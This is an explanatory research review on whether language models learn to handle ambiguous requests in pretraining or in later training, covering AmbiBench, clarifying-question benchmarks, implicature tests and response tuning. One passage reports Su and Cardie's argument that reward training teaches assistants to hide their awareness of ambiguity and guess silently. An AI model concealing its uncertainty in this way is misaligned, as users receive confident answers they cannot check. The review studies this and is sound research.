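# Do language models learn to handle ambiguous requests in pretraining or in later training?

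## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. It writes by choosing continuations one small piece at a time. Assistants such as ChatGPT are language models with further training, and the requests people give them are often ambiguous or underspecified. An ambiguous request has two or more distinct meanings, or readings. An underspecified request leaves out information the assistant needs to do what the user wants, as when someone asks for a picture of a family at breakfast without describing the table. The question is whether assistants learn to handle such requests in pretraining, the long first stage of training on ordinary text, or in the shorter stages that follow.

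When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it listed the handling of ambiguous requests among the system's limitations. Ideally the model would ask when a query was ambiguous, OpenAI (2022) wrote, but "our current models usually guess what the user intended". This described the models of that time, and OpenAI has since added a note that ChatGPT has changed substantially. Even then, ChatGPT sometimes asked. In the first sample conversation in the same post, a user pastes in faulty code, and ChatGPT replies that it needs more context and asks whether this is all of the code. OpenAI did not say which stage of training had produced the guessing.

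### Four responses to one request

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) studies whether models that can recognise ambiguity also ask about it. One of its examples is the question "Who played Annie?" Films of the musical *Annie* came out in 1982, 1999 and 2014, with Aileen Quinn, Alicia Morton and Quvenzhané Wallis respectively in the title role.

A model can infer a reading from context. If the user has been discussing the 2014 remake, "Quvenzhané Wallis" is the right answer and asking a question would only annoy them. The model can also ask a clarifying question, such as "Which version do you mean?" It can list the readings, giving all three names with their years. Or it can make a silent guess, answering "Aileen Quinn" without telling the user that there were other possibilities.

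A model that infers the intended reading from context and one that silently guesses can give the same answer. They differ in whether the context favoured the reading chosen, so a researcher who only counts clarifying questions cannot distinguish them. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) makes a related point about sentences that are ambiguous on paper but clear in practice. "She's from Boston" could mean Boston, Georgia, but it almost never does, and an assistant that asked would be tiresome. Listing the possible readings has a different weakness, because a model can list only the readings it has learned. Su and Cardie's three versions of *Annie*, for example, omit a live 2021 television production with Celina Smith as Annie.

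### Five steps

Zhang and Choi divide the handling of ambiguity into three tasks: determining when clarification is needed, determining what to ask, and responding correctly to the reply. Their first task contains several different skills, and the evidence on those skills differs, so a finer division is useful. To handle "Who played Annie?" by asking, a model must

1. notice that the request has more than one reading,
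2. weigh how likely each reading is,
3. decide whether to ask,
4. phrase a question that separates the readings, and
5. use the reply.

A model can be good at some of these and poor at others. *CLAM* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2022) tested text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that had been through supervised training on human-written examples. By default, the model almost never asked for clarification. Given a handful of labelled examples, it reliably separated ambiguous questions from clear ones. When the researchers prompted it to write a clarifying question, they judged the result correct in 84% of cases on their own set of trivia questions, and in 95% and 99% on two other sets. Prompting could therefore bring out noticing and phrasing in a model that, by default, nearly always decided not to ask.

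Zhang and Choi tested the fifth step on its own. They supplied the clarifying question and the user's reply, and measured how much the model's answers improved. On question answering, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, which had only been pretrained, rose from 31.4% to 45.4% correct, and its chat version, which had been trained further, rose from 37.3% to 47.9%. At 13 billion parameters, the gains were 14.6 points without chat training and 10.9 with it. Zhang and Choi concluded that chat training had brought no consistent improvement in using a reply. Their figures support this for question answering, but not for a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the chat versions gained about twice as much as the others or more.

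### When a question is worth asking

Decision theory has a standard treatment of the third step, deciding. Suppose the context leaves a model with probabilities of 0.5 for the 1982 film, 0.3 for the 1999 film and 0.2 for the 2014 film, and that a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Guessing the 1982 film has an expected score of 0.5. If the model asks, the user's reply identifies the film, and the model uses the reply correctly, the score is 1 minus a penalty for the user's time and patience. Asking is therefore better when the penalty is below 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. In general, the threshold is 1 minus the largest probability. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04, it falls to 0.1, as in the "She's from Boston" case.

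*Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people make this choice, calls the quantity expected regret. It is the average loss from acting now instead of acting with full information, and it equals the expected value of perfect information in decision theory. Expected regret rises with the stakes. If a wrong answer scores −4 instead of 0, guessing has an expected score of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.5, and a question is worth asking if it lowers the score by no more than 2.5.

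A poorly phrased question is worth less. "Do you mean the 1982 film?" gets a yes half the time. After a no, the model still has to guess between 1999 and 2014, and choosing the likelier one gives the right answer in another 30% of all cases. Asking this question therefore raises the model's chance of being right from 50% to 80%, so the question is worth 0.3, against 0.5 for "Which version?" *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question, for requests of any kind, as the expected worth of the best response after the answer minus the worth of the best response available now. This value depends on what the user wants. If the breakfast picture is for a furniture catalogue, a question about the wood of the table is worth more than one about the food.

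The same calculation applies to listing the readings. A full list is certain to contain the right answer but takes longer to read, though only slightly longer with three films. Tsvilodub and colleagues had 125 people choose replies to questions such as a customer's "What drinks do you have?" When the customer's preference was uncertain, participants were more likely to list everything if the menu was short and more likely to ask if it was long.

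The simple rule assumes that the conversation ends with the answer. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, drop that assumption and let the user correct a wrong answer. If a correction takes the user as much effort as answering a question, guessing "Aileen Quinn" is better than asking, because the user makes that effort half the time instead of every time. Their method evaluates both options by simulating the user's likely replies. When corrections were available, it asked fewer questions and needed fewer exchanges in total, while every other method they compared needed more.

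But users can correct an answer only if they notice that it is wrong, and the simulated user in that experiment objected to every answer that missed the intended reading. MIT Technology Review (2022) described a demonstration in which OpenAI's John Schulman asked ChatGPT about diffusion models, a type of image generator, and got a correct answer only on the fourth try. Schulman knew the subject and could recognize the wrong answers. Someone who has never heard of the 1999 *Annie* has no reason to question the name Aileen Quinn, so it matters whether the answer makes clear which version the model assumed.

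Model scores also depend on how much a benchmark penalizes needless questions. Kuhn and colleagues multiplied the credit for a correct answer by 0.8 when the model had asked for clarification of a clear question, though they acknowledged that 0.8 was arbitrary. With no penalty, a model that always asked scored 53.5%, close to the 54.8% of a model that asked selectively. When a needless question halved the credit, the scores were 40.4% and 53.9%, respectively. A benchmark without a penalty will therefore overrate a model that asks about everything.

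### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, the model adjusts its internal numerical settings, called weights, to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. At this point it has no user and no instruction to be helpful. A model with only pretraining is called a base model. All later training is called post-training, and it has three main forms.

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, trains the model on example requests paired with good responses. For ChatGPT, OpenAI had people write conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. If the assistant in such examples seldom asks questions, the model has few to imitate.

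Preference training trains a model to give responses that people, or another model standing in for them, prefer. OpenAI picked a message the model had written, sampled several alternatives, and had trainers rank them. It used the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly a person would rate a response. It then used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to make responses with high predicted ratings more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a later alternative, trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model.

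In this kind of ranking, trainers compare single messages. They judge a clarifying question against complete answers before the user can reply, so its benefit may not show. OpenAI also reported that its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. A penalty on clarifying questions at this stage is plausible but unproven, because OpenAI published no figures on how its trainers ranked them.

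Reinforcement learning can also use a reward that measures the outcome of a task. M R and colleagues took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each, and had another model play a user who knew the full description. The assistant asked this user questions and then wrote a final description, and its reward was the share of hidden details that the description contained. For each request, the researchers ran 32 conversations and subtracted the group's average reward from each one's reward. Training made conversations with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. This method can reward a question for the information it elicits, even though the reward comes several turns later, which ranking single messages cannot do.

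Papers on clarification use "base model" in two senses. In this report it means a model with pretraining only, such as davinci, the GPT-3 model Kuhn and colleagues used for part of their work. M R and colleagues use "base" for Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode switched on, meaning the model before their own training, although its developer, Alibaba, had already given it extensive post-training. Zhang and Choi call all the models in one of their experiments "base LLMs", including chat versions. A reader who missed this difference could mistake a gain over an already tuned assistant for a gain over pretraining, and so credit post-training in general with the effect of one extra round.

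### Three hypotheses

Three hypotheses about how language models come to handle ambiguous requests predict different results. The latent hypothesis is that pretraining already gives a model what it needs, and a prompt or a little training brings the behaviour out. The teaching hypothesis is that pretraining does not supply what the model needs, and it learns the behaviour only from examples or rewards that involve clarification. The suppression hypothesis is that the behaviour is partly present after pretraining, and later training reduces it.

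| Hypothesis | A base model with a suitable prompt | The effect of post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Latent | Notices ambiguity and writes usable questions | A few examples bring the behaviour out, and many more add little |
| Teaching | Misses ambiguity, or asks questions that do not separate the readings | Skill grows with the number and variety of training conversations that include clarification |
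| Suppression | Asks, or admits doubt, more often than the finished assistant | Asking declines from one stage to the next while scores on explicit tests of ambiguity hold up |

Each account has some initial support. When prompted to write clarifying questions, davinci wrote correct ones in 97%, 99% and 92% of cases on Kuhn and colleagues' three sets, about as well as its instruction-tuned relative, though it was less reliable at detecting ambiguity. This fits the latent hypothesis for phrasing questions, but the prompt told the model to ask, so the result doesn't show whether it would ask without being told to. Kuhn and colleagues also conjectured that models seldom ask because their pretraining or fine-tuning data contain few dialogues with clarifying questions. This is the teaching hypothesis applied to the habit of asking, but they did not test it.

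Su and Cardie favour suppression, arguing that training teaches a model to hide its awareness of ambiguity when expressing doubt does not earn a high reward. Their experiments covered ten finished assistants and no base model, so they show a gap between recognising ambiguity and acting on it, but not that reward caused the gap. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, come closer to testing this by comparing models after supervised training and after preference training. They reported that supervised training did not improve the checking of mutual understanding and that preference training eroded it. More than one hypothesis could be true. A base model could have a latent ability to notice ambiguity but need to be taught to ask about it, and preference training could then make it less likely to ask.

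### How a change of format can pass for a new ability

The results of comparing a base model with the assistant built from it are easy to misread, because instruction tuning teaches the conversational format along with everything else. Given only the text "Who played Annie?", a base model may well write another trivia question, because quiz sheets continue that way and it has no instruction to treat the text as a message awaiting a reply. If the assistant asks "Which version?" and the base model does not, the difference may come from the format alone, and both models may be equally able to notice that the question could refer to any of three films.

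Changing the wording of a prompt can have large effects even within a single model. Su and Cardie tested GPT-4o on questions from AmbigQA, a dataset of search questions that annotators marked as ambiguous or clear. When they asked it to classify the questions, it labelled 80.3% of the ambiguous ones as ambiguous. When they simply asked it the questions, 0.5% of its responses were requests for clarification. Both figures come from the same weights, although the 80.3% overstates how well the model distinguishes ambiguous questions from clear ones, since it also labelled most of the clear questions as ambiguous.

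Zhang and Choi saw a smaller effect of the same kind. They gave models the intended reading either as a clarifying question with its answer or as a rewritten request with the missing detail added. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model answered 47.9% of questions correctly with the exchange and 42.0% with the rewrite. Zhang and Choi think the rewrites did worse because they were stilted, since annotators had made as few edits as possible, while the exchanges looked more like pretraining text.

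A fair comparison between a base model and an assistant has to use the same format for both. Researchers can give both models the same worked examples in the prompt. They can also train the base model on ordinary conversations that contain no clarifying questions, which teaches it to take turns but not when to ask. If the model then asks sensible clarifying questions, the ability came from pretraining. If it converses fluently but still guesses what the user meant, at least the habit of asking must come from elsewhere.

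## Inferring an unstated task: the AmbiBench experiments

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, December 2022) introduced AmbiBench, a benchmark that measures how well models and people can work out a task that the prompt does not fully state. The researchers gave base models, post-trained models and people the same prompts in the same layout. The models are now several generations old, but one experiment still bears on where the ability comes from. In it, the researchers gave a base model a small amount of training with known contents and compared the result with a control.

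In AmbiBench, the inputs are clear but the task is uncertain, as when someone sorts two documents into folders, hands over the rest and says "carry on like this". This differs from a question like "Who played Annie?", where the task is clearly to answer the question but the question itself is unclear.

### Six tasks in three pairs

Each task is to label short sentences X or Y by a single feature, such as whether the sentence mentions an animal. The six features form three pairs, and every sentence contains both features of one pair.

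| First feature | Second feature | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human or animal subject | Indoor or outdoor location | The duck is in the canyon |
| Religious or secular leader | "He" or "she" | She is in the theatre with the bishop |
| Proper or common noun | Negated or not | Noam Chomsky was not in the restaurant |

If the sentence about the duck has the label X, then X could stand for animals or for outdoor places. In the first experiment a prompt held an instruction, two labelled sentences, and a third sentence for the model to label:

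| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| The duck is in the marsh | X |
| The critic is in the theatre | Y |
| The bear is in the museum | ? |

An informative instruction names the feature. The sentence about the bear gets an X if the instruction is to output X for sentences that contain an animal, and a Y if it names outdoor locations instead. An uninformative instruction replaces the feature with "category withheld", and the prompt then gives no reason to prefer either label, because both labelled sentences fit both rules. Tamkin and colleagues also tried the made-up word "wug" in place of "category withheld", and performance stayed the same. They ran 720 prompts on each model for each kind of instruction and averaged over two layouts, one with an arrow before each label and one with the sentence and label written as a question and answer.

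The AmbiBench experiments included four base models from OpenAI, from smallest to largest ada, babbage, curie (6.7 billion parameters) and davinci (175 billion), along with OpenAI's post-trained models, such as text-curie-001. They also included Jurassic-1 Jumbo, a 178-billion-parameter model from AI21, and T0++, a smaller model instruction-tuned on a large collection of tasks. The AmbiBench paper labels OpenAI's post-trained models "human feedback data", which is easy to mistake for RLHF. For text-davinci-002, the supervised training data included model outputs that people had rated highly. OpenAI introduced RLHF with the next model, text-davinci-003, according to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023).

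The human participants came from Prolific, a recruitment service for online studies. They saw the same text as the models and typed X or Y. Each person answered only one prompt, so people, like the models, could not learn from one prompt to the next.

### Using an instruction

With the uninformative instruction, people and many of the models were right about half the time, as expected from guessing between two labels. Some base models did worse because they often produced something other than X or Y. Surprisingly, people got every negation prompt right without being told what to look for, perhaps because "not" stands out to a human reader.

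With the informative instruction, people scored perfectly on all but one task, and text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002 did nearly as well. Every other model did poorly, including the two very large base models, davinci and Jurassic-1 Jumbo, and the smaller post-trained ones. Tamkin and colleagues concluded that a model had to be both large and trained on human feedback data to do well.

The human sample was small. Only 33 people took the informative version, so each task got five or six human answers, compared with about 120 prompts per task for each model. The informative condition has a bigger problem as evidence about pretraining versus later training, because its instructions state the rule and so are not ambiguous. When davinci failed, it failed to apply a stated rule. Instruction tuning is meant to improve that ability, so the gap between davinci and text-davinci-002 in this experiment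 is weak evidence about inferring what a user has left out.

### Working out the rule from examples

The second experiment is a better test of inference. Each prompt had an uninformative instruction and a run of twenty sentences. The model predicted each sentence's label and then saw the correct one, so it could discover the hidden feature as it went. Ninety-six people did the same task, sixteen for each feature, and each person did one run.

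Tamkin and colleagues compared all the results with those of a Bayesian oracle, a hypothetical learner that guesses until the examples have settled the task and then labels every sentence correctly. Its accuracy can be calculated from the design. The first labelled sentence leaves two possible rules, one for each feature. Each later sentence has a one-in-two chance of sharing exactly one feature with the first, in which case its label eliminates one of the rules. After *n* labelled sentences, the task is therefore still open with probability (1/2)^(*n*−1), which is 1/16 after five sentences and about 1/500 after ten. An oracle that guesses while the task is open is right with probability 1 − (1/2)^*n*, or about 97% after five. An ideal learner would do slightly better, because half of the time both rules give the next sentence the same label and it wouldn't need to guess.

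All the models fell well short of the oracle. The best model, text-davinci-002, significantly outperformed the human participants, and text-davinci-003 also outperformed them. Tamkin and colleagues warned against calling this superhuman, since people may tire over twenty near-identical sentences. Most participants, however, spent between four and eight minutes on the task and did not seem to be guessing.

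The base models curie and Jurassic-1 Jumbo did about as well as the human participants, and better than OpenAI's other models apart from the two largest post-trained ones. Curie had no post-training, so pretraining alone can give a model a fair ability to infer an unstated rule from examples. But davinci, with 26 times as many parameters, did worse than curie, so the ability did not simply grow with size. Post-training greatly improved results at davinci's size but worsened them at curie's. Formatting errors do not explain the small models' poor scores, since even the smallest model was reliably producing X or Y by the end of the twenty examples.

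### The fine-tuning test

The strength of text-davinci-002 was puzzling because OpenAI had described its training as a way to make models follow instructions, which is a different skill from inferring a rule from examples. Tamkin and colleagues noticed a possible cause in OpenAI's report that some of the crowdsourced prompts in its training data paired an instruction with a few worked examples. If some of those instructions were vague, the model could have learned to use the examples to work out what they meant.

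The researchers could not inspect OpenAI's data, so they tested the idea by fine-tuning davinci. They trained it on four of the six tasks and tested it on the other two, repeating this three times so that each pair was held out once. Each time, the training set had 272 prompts, 68 from each task, with 4 to 20 labelled sentences per prompt, or about 3,300 short sentences in total. The test set had 240 prompts from the two held-out tasks.

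For the control, they tuned davinci on the same kinds of sentences but let only one of the pair's two features vary within each prompt. For example, every sentence in a prompt might be about a person, with some people indoors and others outdoors, so only location could explain the labels.

The ambiguous training closed the gap to text-davinci-002 on all three pairs of unseen tasks. Over the first eight examples, the tuned davinci seemed to do better than text-davinci-002. The control training produced no improvement.

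### Whether the training taught the ability or brought it out

The main reason to think that the model had the ability before fine-tuning is that it transferred to unseen tasks. A davinci model fine-tuned on subjects, locations, leaders and pronouns also sorted sentences by proper nouns and negation. The 272 prompts could not have taught it what a negation is, so it must have had the concept from pretraining, along with some capacity to check a concept against a list of labels. Fine-tuning changed how it used them.

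The control is the main reason to think that the training taught davinci more than the format. Both versions trained on the same number of prompts, with the same layout, letters and vocabulary. If davinci had only needed practice with the format, the control should have helped too, but davinci improved only after training on examples in which two rules were possible until later evidence showed which one applied.

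The control version's failure does not prove that the ability was absent, though. In a control prompt, only the feature that determines the label changes, so a model could do well by looking for whatever varies. That strategy is useless on the test, where both features vary. The control version may have learned this shortcut, which may have hidden a latent ability.

The unseen tasks also closely resembled the training tasks. In all of them, a templated sentence has two binary features, and one of the features determines which of two letters is the correct label. This structure is built into the oracle. People and the untuned davinci were not told about it, so from the prompt alone the label could have depended on the sentence's length or on a particular word. Fine-tuning on 272 such prompts could train a model to consider only a few broad features. This would help most when examples are scarce,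 which is where the tuned davinci seemed to beat text-davinci-002. Tamkin and colleagues suggested that such training may produce a general capacity to handle ambiguous tasks. Testing this would require tasks with a different structure, such as ordinary requests with a missing detail.

Varying the amount of training would also have helped, because the latent and teaching hypotheses differ on how much extra examples should add, but Tamkin and colleagues reported only one training size. Given their evidence, the most likely account is that pretraining supplied the concepts and much of the inference, and a small amount of later training taught the model to keep two explanations open until an example rules one out.

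### Answers without questions

AmbiBench required models to answer X or Y. After two labelled sentences and an uninformative instruction, a helpful assistant would ask whether the user is sorting by animals or by places, but the benchmark would score that question as a wrong answer. AmbiBench measures how well a model weighs the possible interpretations of a task, but not whether it would ask for clarification. Researchers have since had to train and test models for that separately.

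In one appendix, Tamkin and colleagues asked some models directly to name the withheld category after the twenty examples. Text-davinci-003, a post-trained model, often replied that it could not answer without further context, so they reworded the prompt to ask for its "best guess", which was reasonable for their purposes.

Even with the new wording, the models had trouble naming the rule they were applying. They sometimes succeeded for religious leaders and proper nouns and mostly failed on the other four tasks, although each task had only ten or twenty attempts. A model that sorts sentences correctly by negation but cannot state the rule would find it hard to ask a clarifying question about whether the user meant negation.

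In a second appendix, the researchers gave text-davinci-002 two examples of commands that create storage space on Amazon's cloud service. Both were for people with Japanese names, and both placed the storage in Japan. They then asked for a command for someone like Margaret Richards. The examples didn't show whether the company keeps all its storage in Japan or chooses a region to suit each person. The model sometimes kept the Japanese region and sometimes chose another, which it did far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. After one further example with a name of the same origin, it nearly always chose the right region. In a long command, a user could easily overlook the region and never learn that the model had guessed between two readings.

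### Did davinci and text-davinci-002 share their pretraining?

Comparing davinci with text-davinci-002 does not isolate the effect of post-training, because OpenAI did not make one from the other. According to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, davinci is the base of the GPT-3 series, while OpenAI made text-davinci-002 from code-davinci-002, the base of the GPT-3.5 series. *Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code* (2023) gives the same lineage and cites OpenAI's own index of its models. A web note, *GPT 3.5*, copies the index's description of the GPT-3.5 series, which was trained on a blend of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021.

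The gap in AmbiBench between davinci and text-davinci-002 therefore has at least two causes, different pretraining and post-training. Tamkin and colleagues said in an appendix that the two kinds of model might differ in size and training data, but their main conclusion, that large scale and human feedback data work only in combination, depends on this comparison. Kuhn and colleagues' comparison of the two models on clarifying questions has the same problem. Curie and text-curie-001 are probably a better match, since both belong to the older GPT-3 generation. In that pair, post-training made inference from examples worse.

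How OpenAI made text-davinci-002 does not affect the fine-tuning test, which compared davinci before and after fine-tuning on 272 prompts. The gain came from those prompts.

### Implied meaning in models with the same pretraining

Better-matched pairs exist for a related skill, understanding what a speaker implies. If Esther invites Juan to a party and he replies "I have to work", she infers from context that he means no, though he hasn't mentioned the party. An assistant makes a similar inference when it fills a gap in a request.

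Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested this on 600 short exchanges. They appended "which means yes" or "which means no" to each exchange and checked which version the model found more probable. For most of the models, this test doesn't require conversation, so it is fair to base models. They tried six prompt wordings, each with different numbers of worked examples. Guessing would score 50%, and people averaged 86.2%.

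| Base model and tuned model | Same pretraining? | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci) and text-davinci-001 | Yes | 57.7% and 72.3% | 68.7% and 74.5% |
| Cohere's 52-billion-parameter base and command models | Yes | 58.5% and 60.2% | 65.1% and 75.4% |
| GPT-3 (davinci) and text-davinci-002 | No | 57.7% and 70.6% | 68.7% and 79.6% |

With five worked examples, instruction tuning added about 6 points in OpenAI's matched pair of base and tuned models and 10 in Cohere's. Without examples, OpenAI's tuned model was far ahead of its base model, while Cohere's was level with its base model and jumped ahead after a single example. Ruis and colleagues suspected that the example had only shown Cohere's model the yes-or-no format. They retested both tuned models with random answers in the examples, and the scores did not fall.

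The table also gives a rough idea of how much different pretraining can distort a comparison. With five examples, text-davinci-002 was 10.9 points ahead of davinci, and text-davinci-001 was 5.8 ahead. Some of the roughly 5-point gap between the two may come from text-davinci-002's newer pretraining, although OpenAI could also have improved its instruction data in the meantime.

Other kinds of tuning did not help. BlenderBot, which was tuned on dialogue, scored about 53% with or without examples. T0 and Flan-T5, which were tuned with one instruction per dataset, stayed between 47% and 62%. Only the models whose tuning data had a new instruction for each example improved, and Ruis and colleagues guessed that the variety of tasks was responsible. These comparisons are looser than the matched pairs, because the three models are much smaller and have different pretraining. Still, BlenderBot's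 score is a reason to doubt that tuning on dialogue is enough to teach a model what people mean.

Ruis and colleagues concluded that pretraining alone had not yet produced an understanding of implied meaning, though it might at a much larger scale. By a straight-line projection, a base model like GPT-3 would need 642 billion parameters to match people, and a tuned model like Cohere's would need 125 billion.

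Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) disagreed in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, objecting that a choice between yes and no is a crude test and that OpenAI had not disclosed how it trained its models. The second objection is weaker for the Cohere pair, since Cohere made its command model by tuning the base model. Yu and colleagues tested models with public weights. Six came in three versions (after pretraining, after supervised tuning and after preference training with DPO) and four were base models only, making 22 versions in all. Each item gave two replies to the same remark. For example, a man asked on a Friday whether he is going to the gym might say that he has been slacking and needs to catch up, or "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model had to explain what the speaker meant by each reply and why he would choose it over the other. GPT-4.1 then scored the explanation out of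 10 against a reference answer.

Base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged about 6, and models after DPO generally scored 8 or more. In direct comparisons, GPT-4.1 preferred the DPO version to the base version 80% to 90% of the time. Supervised tuning helped less consistently. Tuned models usually beat their base models, but for the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, an open research model, GPT-4.1 preferred the base model 56.7% of the time. This result is an exception to the gains that Yu and colleagues describe at every stage across model families and sizes.

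A 6 is hard to interpret, because a fluent explanation that misses the point could still earn some credit. The rise from 6 to 8 is also hard to interpret. GPT-4o wrote the reference explanations, and three of the authors checked them. Preference training teaches models to write in the tidy style of an assistant, so a DPO model's explanation could resemble the reference more closely without showing a better understanding of what the speaker meant. Human ratings on part of the data agreed well with GPT-4.1's, but human raters may like tidy explanations too. Ruis and colleagues' test avoids this problem because it compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which the model's writing style cannot affect.

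The two studies' results are more alike than their conclusions suggest. In both, base models did better than chance and tuned models did better still. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) summarises earlier work that also found tuned models ahead of their own base models, and DPO ahead of supervised tuning when the training data concern implied meaning. The remaining disagreement is about how to describe a base model that scores 68.7% where people score 86.2%.

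Later studies of training repeat the pattern of AmbiBench's fine-tuning test. In *Understand the Implication* (2025), researchers trained models to reason explicitly about indirect answers to questions, and the models then improved on figurative language and on presuppositions, which are things a sentence takes for granted. Models trained on the correct labels alone improved less. As with AmbiBench, the transfer suggests that training drew on something already present, and the advantage of explicit reasoning over labels alone suggests that the content of the training data mattered.

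Changes to the prompt have had mixed results. In Ruis and colleagues' test, GPT-4 reached 86.5%, matching people, when the worked examples spelled out their reasoning. But GPT-4 had been through post-training, and the same kind of prompt did not help two classes of base model. *DRInQ* (2026) tried four prompts that either countered errors the models had been making or led them through the reasoning. The prompts helped, but the models still scored below the human annotators' average with every one. This is some evidence against the view that pretraining had taught the models everything they needed and they only lacked a suitable prompt, but four prompts are a small sample of the possible ones.

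### Ninety instruction-tuned models

All these studies depend on what a developer chose to put into its training data. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, did the instruction tuning themselves. They tuned 90 models, each on 20,000 examples, from three base models (LLaMA-2 in two sizes and Mistral 7B). The standard training mixture covered 37 tasks. They then compared each tuned model without examples in the prompt to its base model with examples.

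Across a range of tasks, the two sets of scores had a significant rank correlation, meaning that a tuned model mostly did well on the same tasks as its base model. Bigoulaeva and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning extends what a base model can do but creates no fundamentally new capabilities. Their figures for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 show where this holds.

| Task | In the tuning data? | Guessing | Base model with examples | Tuned model |
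|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | Yes | 33% | 37.0% | 80.7% |
| QNLI: does a sentence answer a question? | No, but similar tasks were | 50% | 51.3% | 61.7% |
| SocialIQA: reasoning about social situations | No | 33% | 63.7% | 61.1% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | No | 14% | 14.0% | 13.2% |

On the two tasks that had nothing to do with the tuning data, the tuned model was no better than the base model. On SNLI, it scored more than twice as high as the base model, which was barely above guessing. A rank correlation can hide a gain of this size because it compares only the order of the tasks, not the distance between scores. The correlation would also be positive for almost any two models, since some tasks are harder than others.

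In a further experiment, Bigoulaeva and colleagues separated the effect of similar training tasks from that of instruction tuning in general. They first left every inference task out of the tuning data and tested the model on one of them, MNLI, which resembles SNLI. The base model with examples had scored 41.5%. The model scored 37.6% after tuning on text-generation tasks alone and 51.2% after tuning on all the non-inference tasks. Adding QNLI to those tasks raised the score to 56.5%, and adding MNLI itself raised it to 64.8%. The overall trend was not statistically significant, which they attributed to the small number of tasks.

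The rise with closer training data fits the teaching hypothesis. The 51.2% is harder to explain that way, because the model's tuning data included no inference examples, yet it beat the base model that had inference examples in its prompt. Unrelated training seems to have brought out an ability that the examples had not. A base model's score with a few examples is therefore a lower limit on what it learned in pretraining, and this applies to davinci's poor results on AmbiBench too. None of Bigoulaeva and colleagues' tasks involves an ambiguous request, so the study supports the latent hypothesis for language skills in general but leaves open how far that hypothesis extends to ambiguity. Tuning a base model on responses alone, without the instructions, is a more direct way to find out what it learned in pretraining.

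## Base models made to converse without instruction training

Response tuning trains a base model on an assistant's replies without the requests that led to them. The model can learn what a reply looks like but not which reply goes with which request, so if it then answers requests sensibly, it must have learned that link in pretraining. Response tuning is therefore a good way to get a base model to converse while teaching it very little about users. A prompt can partly achieve this without any training.

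### Templates and worked examples

According to *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), a base model given a bare question may repeat it, make up more questions, add background, or answer in a way that people find unhelpful. The repeated and made-up questions don't count as clarifying questions because they aren't directed at the user.

A simple template that puts the request under the heading "Query" and leaves a space under "Answer" helps a base model by showing it where its reply should begin. Lin and colleagues added a description of the assistant and as few as three worked examples, the same ones for every request. On 1,000 test instructions, base models with this prompt matched or beat some instruction-trained models, including Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-70B-chat.

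Lin and colleagues also measured how much post-training changes a model's choice of words. They had a chat model write a reply and checked how the base model ranked each token the chat model chose. With Llama-2-7B, the base model ranked the chosen token first 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The differences were mostly in stylistic words, such as "Thank" and "However", and were largest near the start of a reply. They concluded that post-training mainly teaches a model the style of an assistant.

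This conclusion may not extend to asking questions, because the first word or two of a reply, such as "Which" or "Aileen", largely determines whether the model asks or guesses. Two models could match on nearly every later word and still treat ambiguous requests in opposite ways. The measurement also gave the base model the chat model's own words as context, so after "Aileen" it only had to predict "Quinn".

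The worked examples may also lead a base model that imitates them to guess what the user meant more often than it otherwise would. Lin and colleagues wrote them to affirm the request, give background, list points in detail and end with a summary, which leaves no room for asking the user to clarify.

### Training on responses alone

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained two base models on LIMA, a set of 1,030 requests with carefully chosen responses, after replacing every request with empty text. They compared each with the same base model trained on the full pairs, using the AlpacaEval benchmark. In AlpacaEval, another language model picks the better of two replies, and a correction removes the advantage of longer ones. Two equally good models would each win half the time.

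An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, ran much the same test on four base models with three sets of responses, of 1,000 to 52,000 examples. They repeated it on OLMo-7B, an open model that Hewitt and colleagues had used.

| Base model | Study | Untuned: wins against the instruction-tuned version | Response-tuned: wins against the instruction-tuned version |
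|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Hewitt and colleagues | 2.4% | 43.3% |
| OLMo-7B | Hewitt and colleagues | 4.7% | 43.7% |
| OLMo-7B | An and colleagues | not reported | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | An and colleagues | not reported | 37.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | An and colleagues | not reported | 40.0% |

An and colleagues also had three students judge replies to 805 instructions. The students found 1% to 6% of the untuned models' replies acceptable, against 81% to 97% after response tuning and 86% to 99% after instruction tuning. Compared with response tuning, instruction tuning mostly improved attention to detail. On a test that breaks each request into separate requirements, the response-tuned Llama-3.1-8B met 69% of them and the instruction-tuned version 77%.

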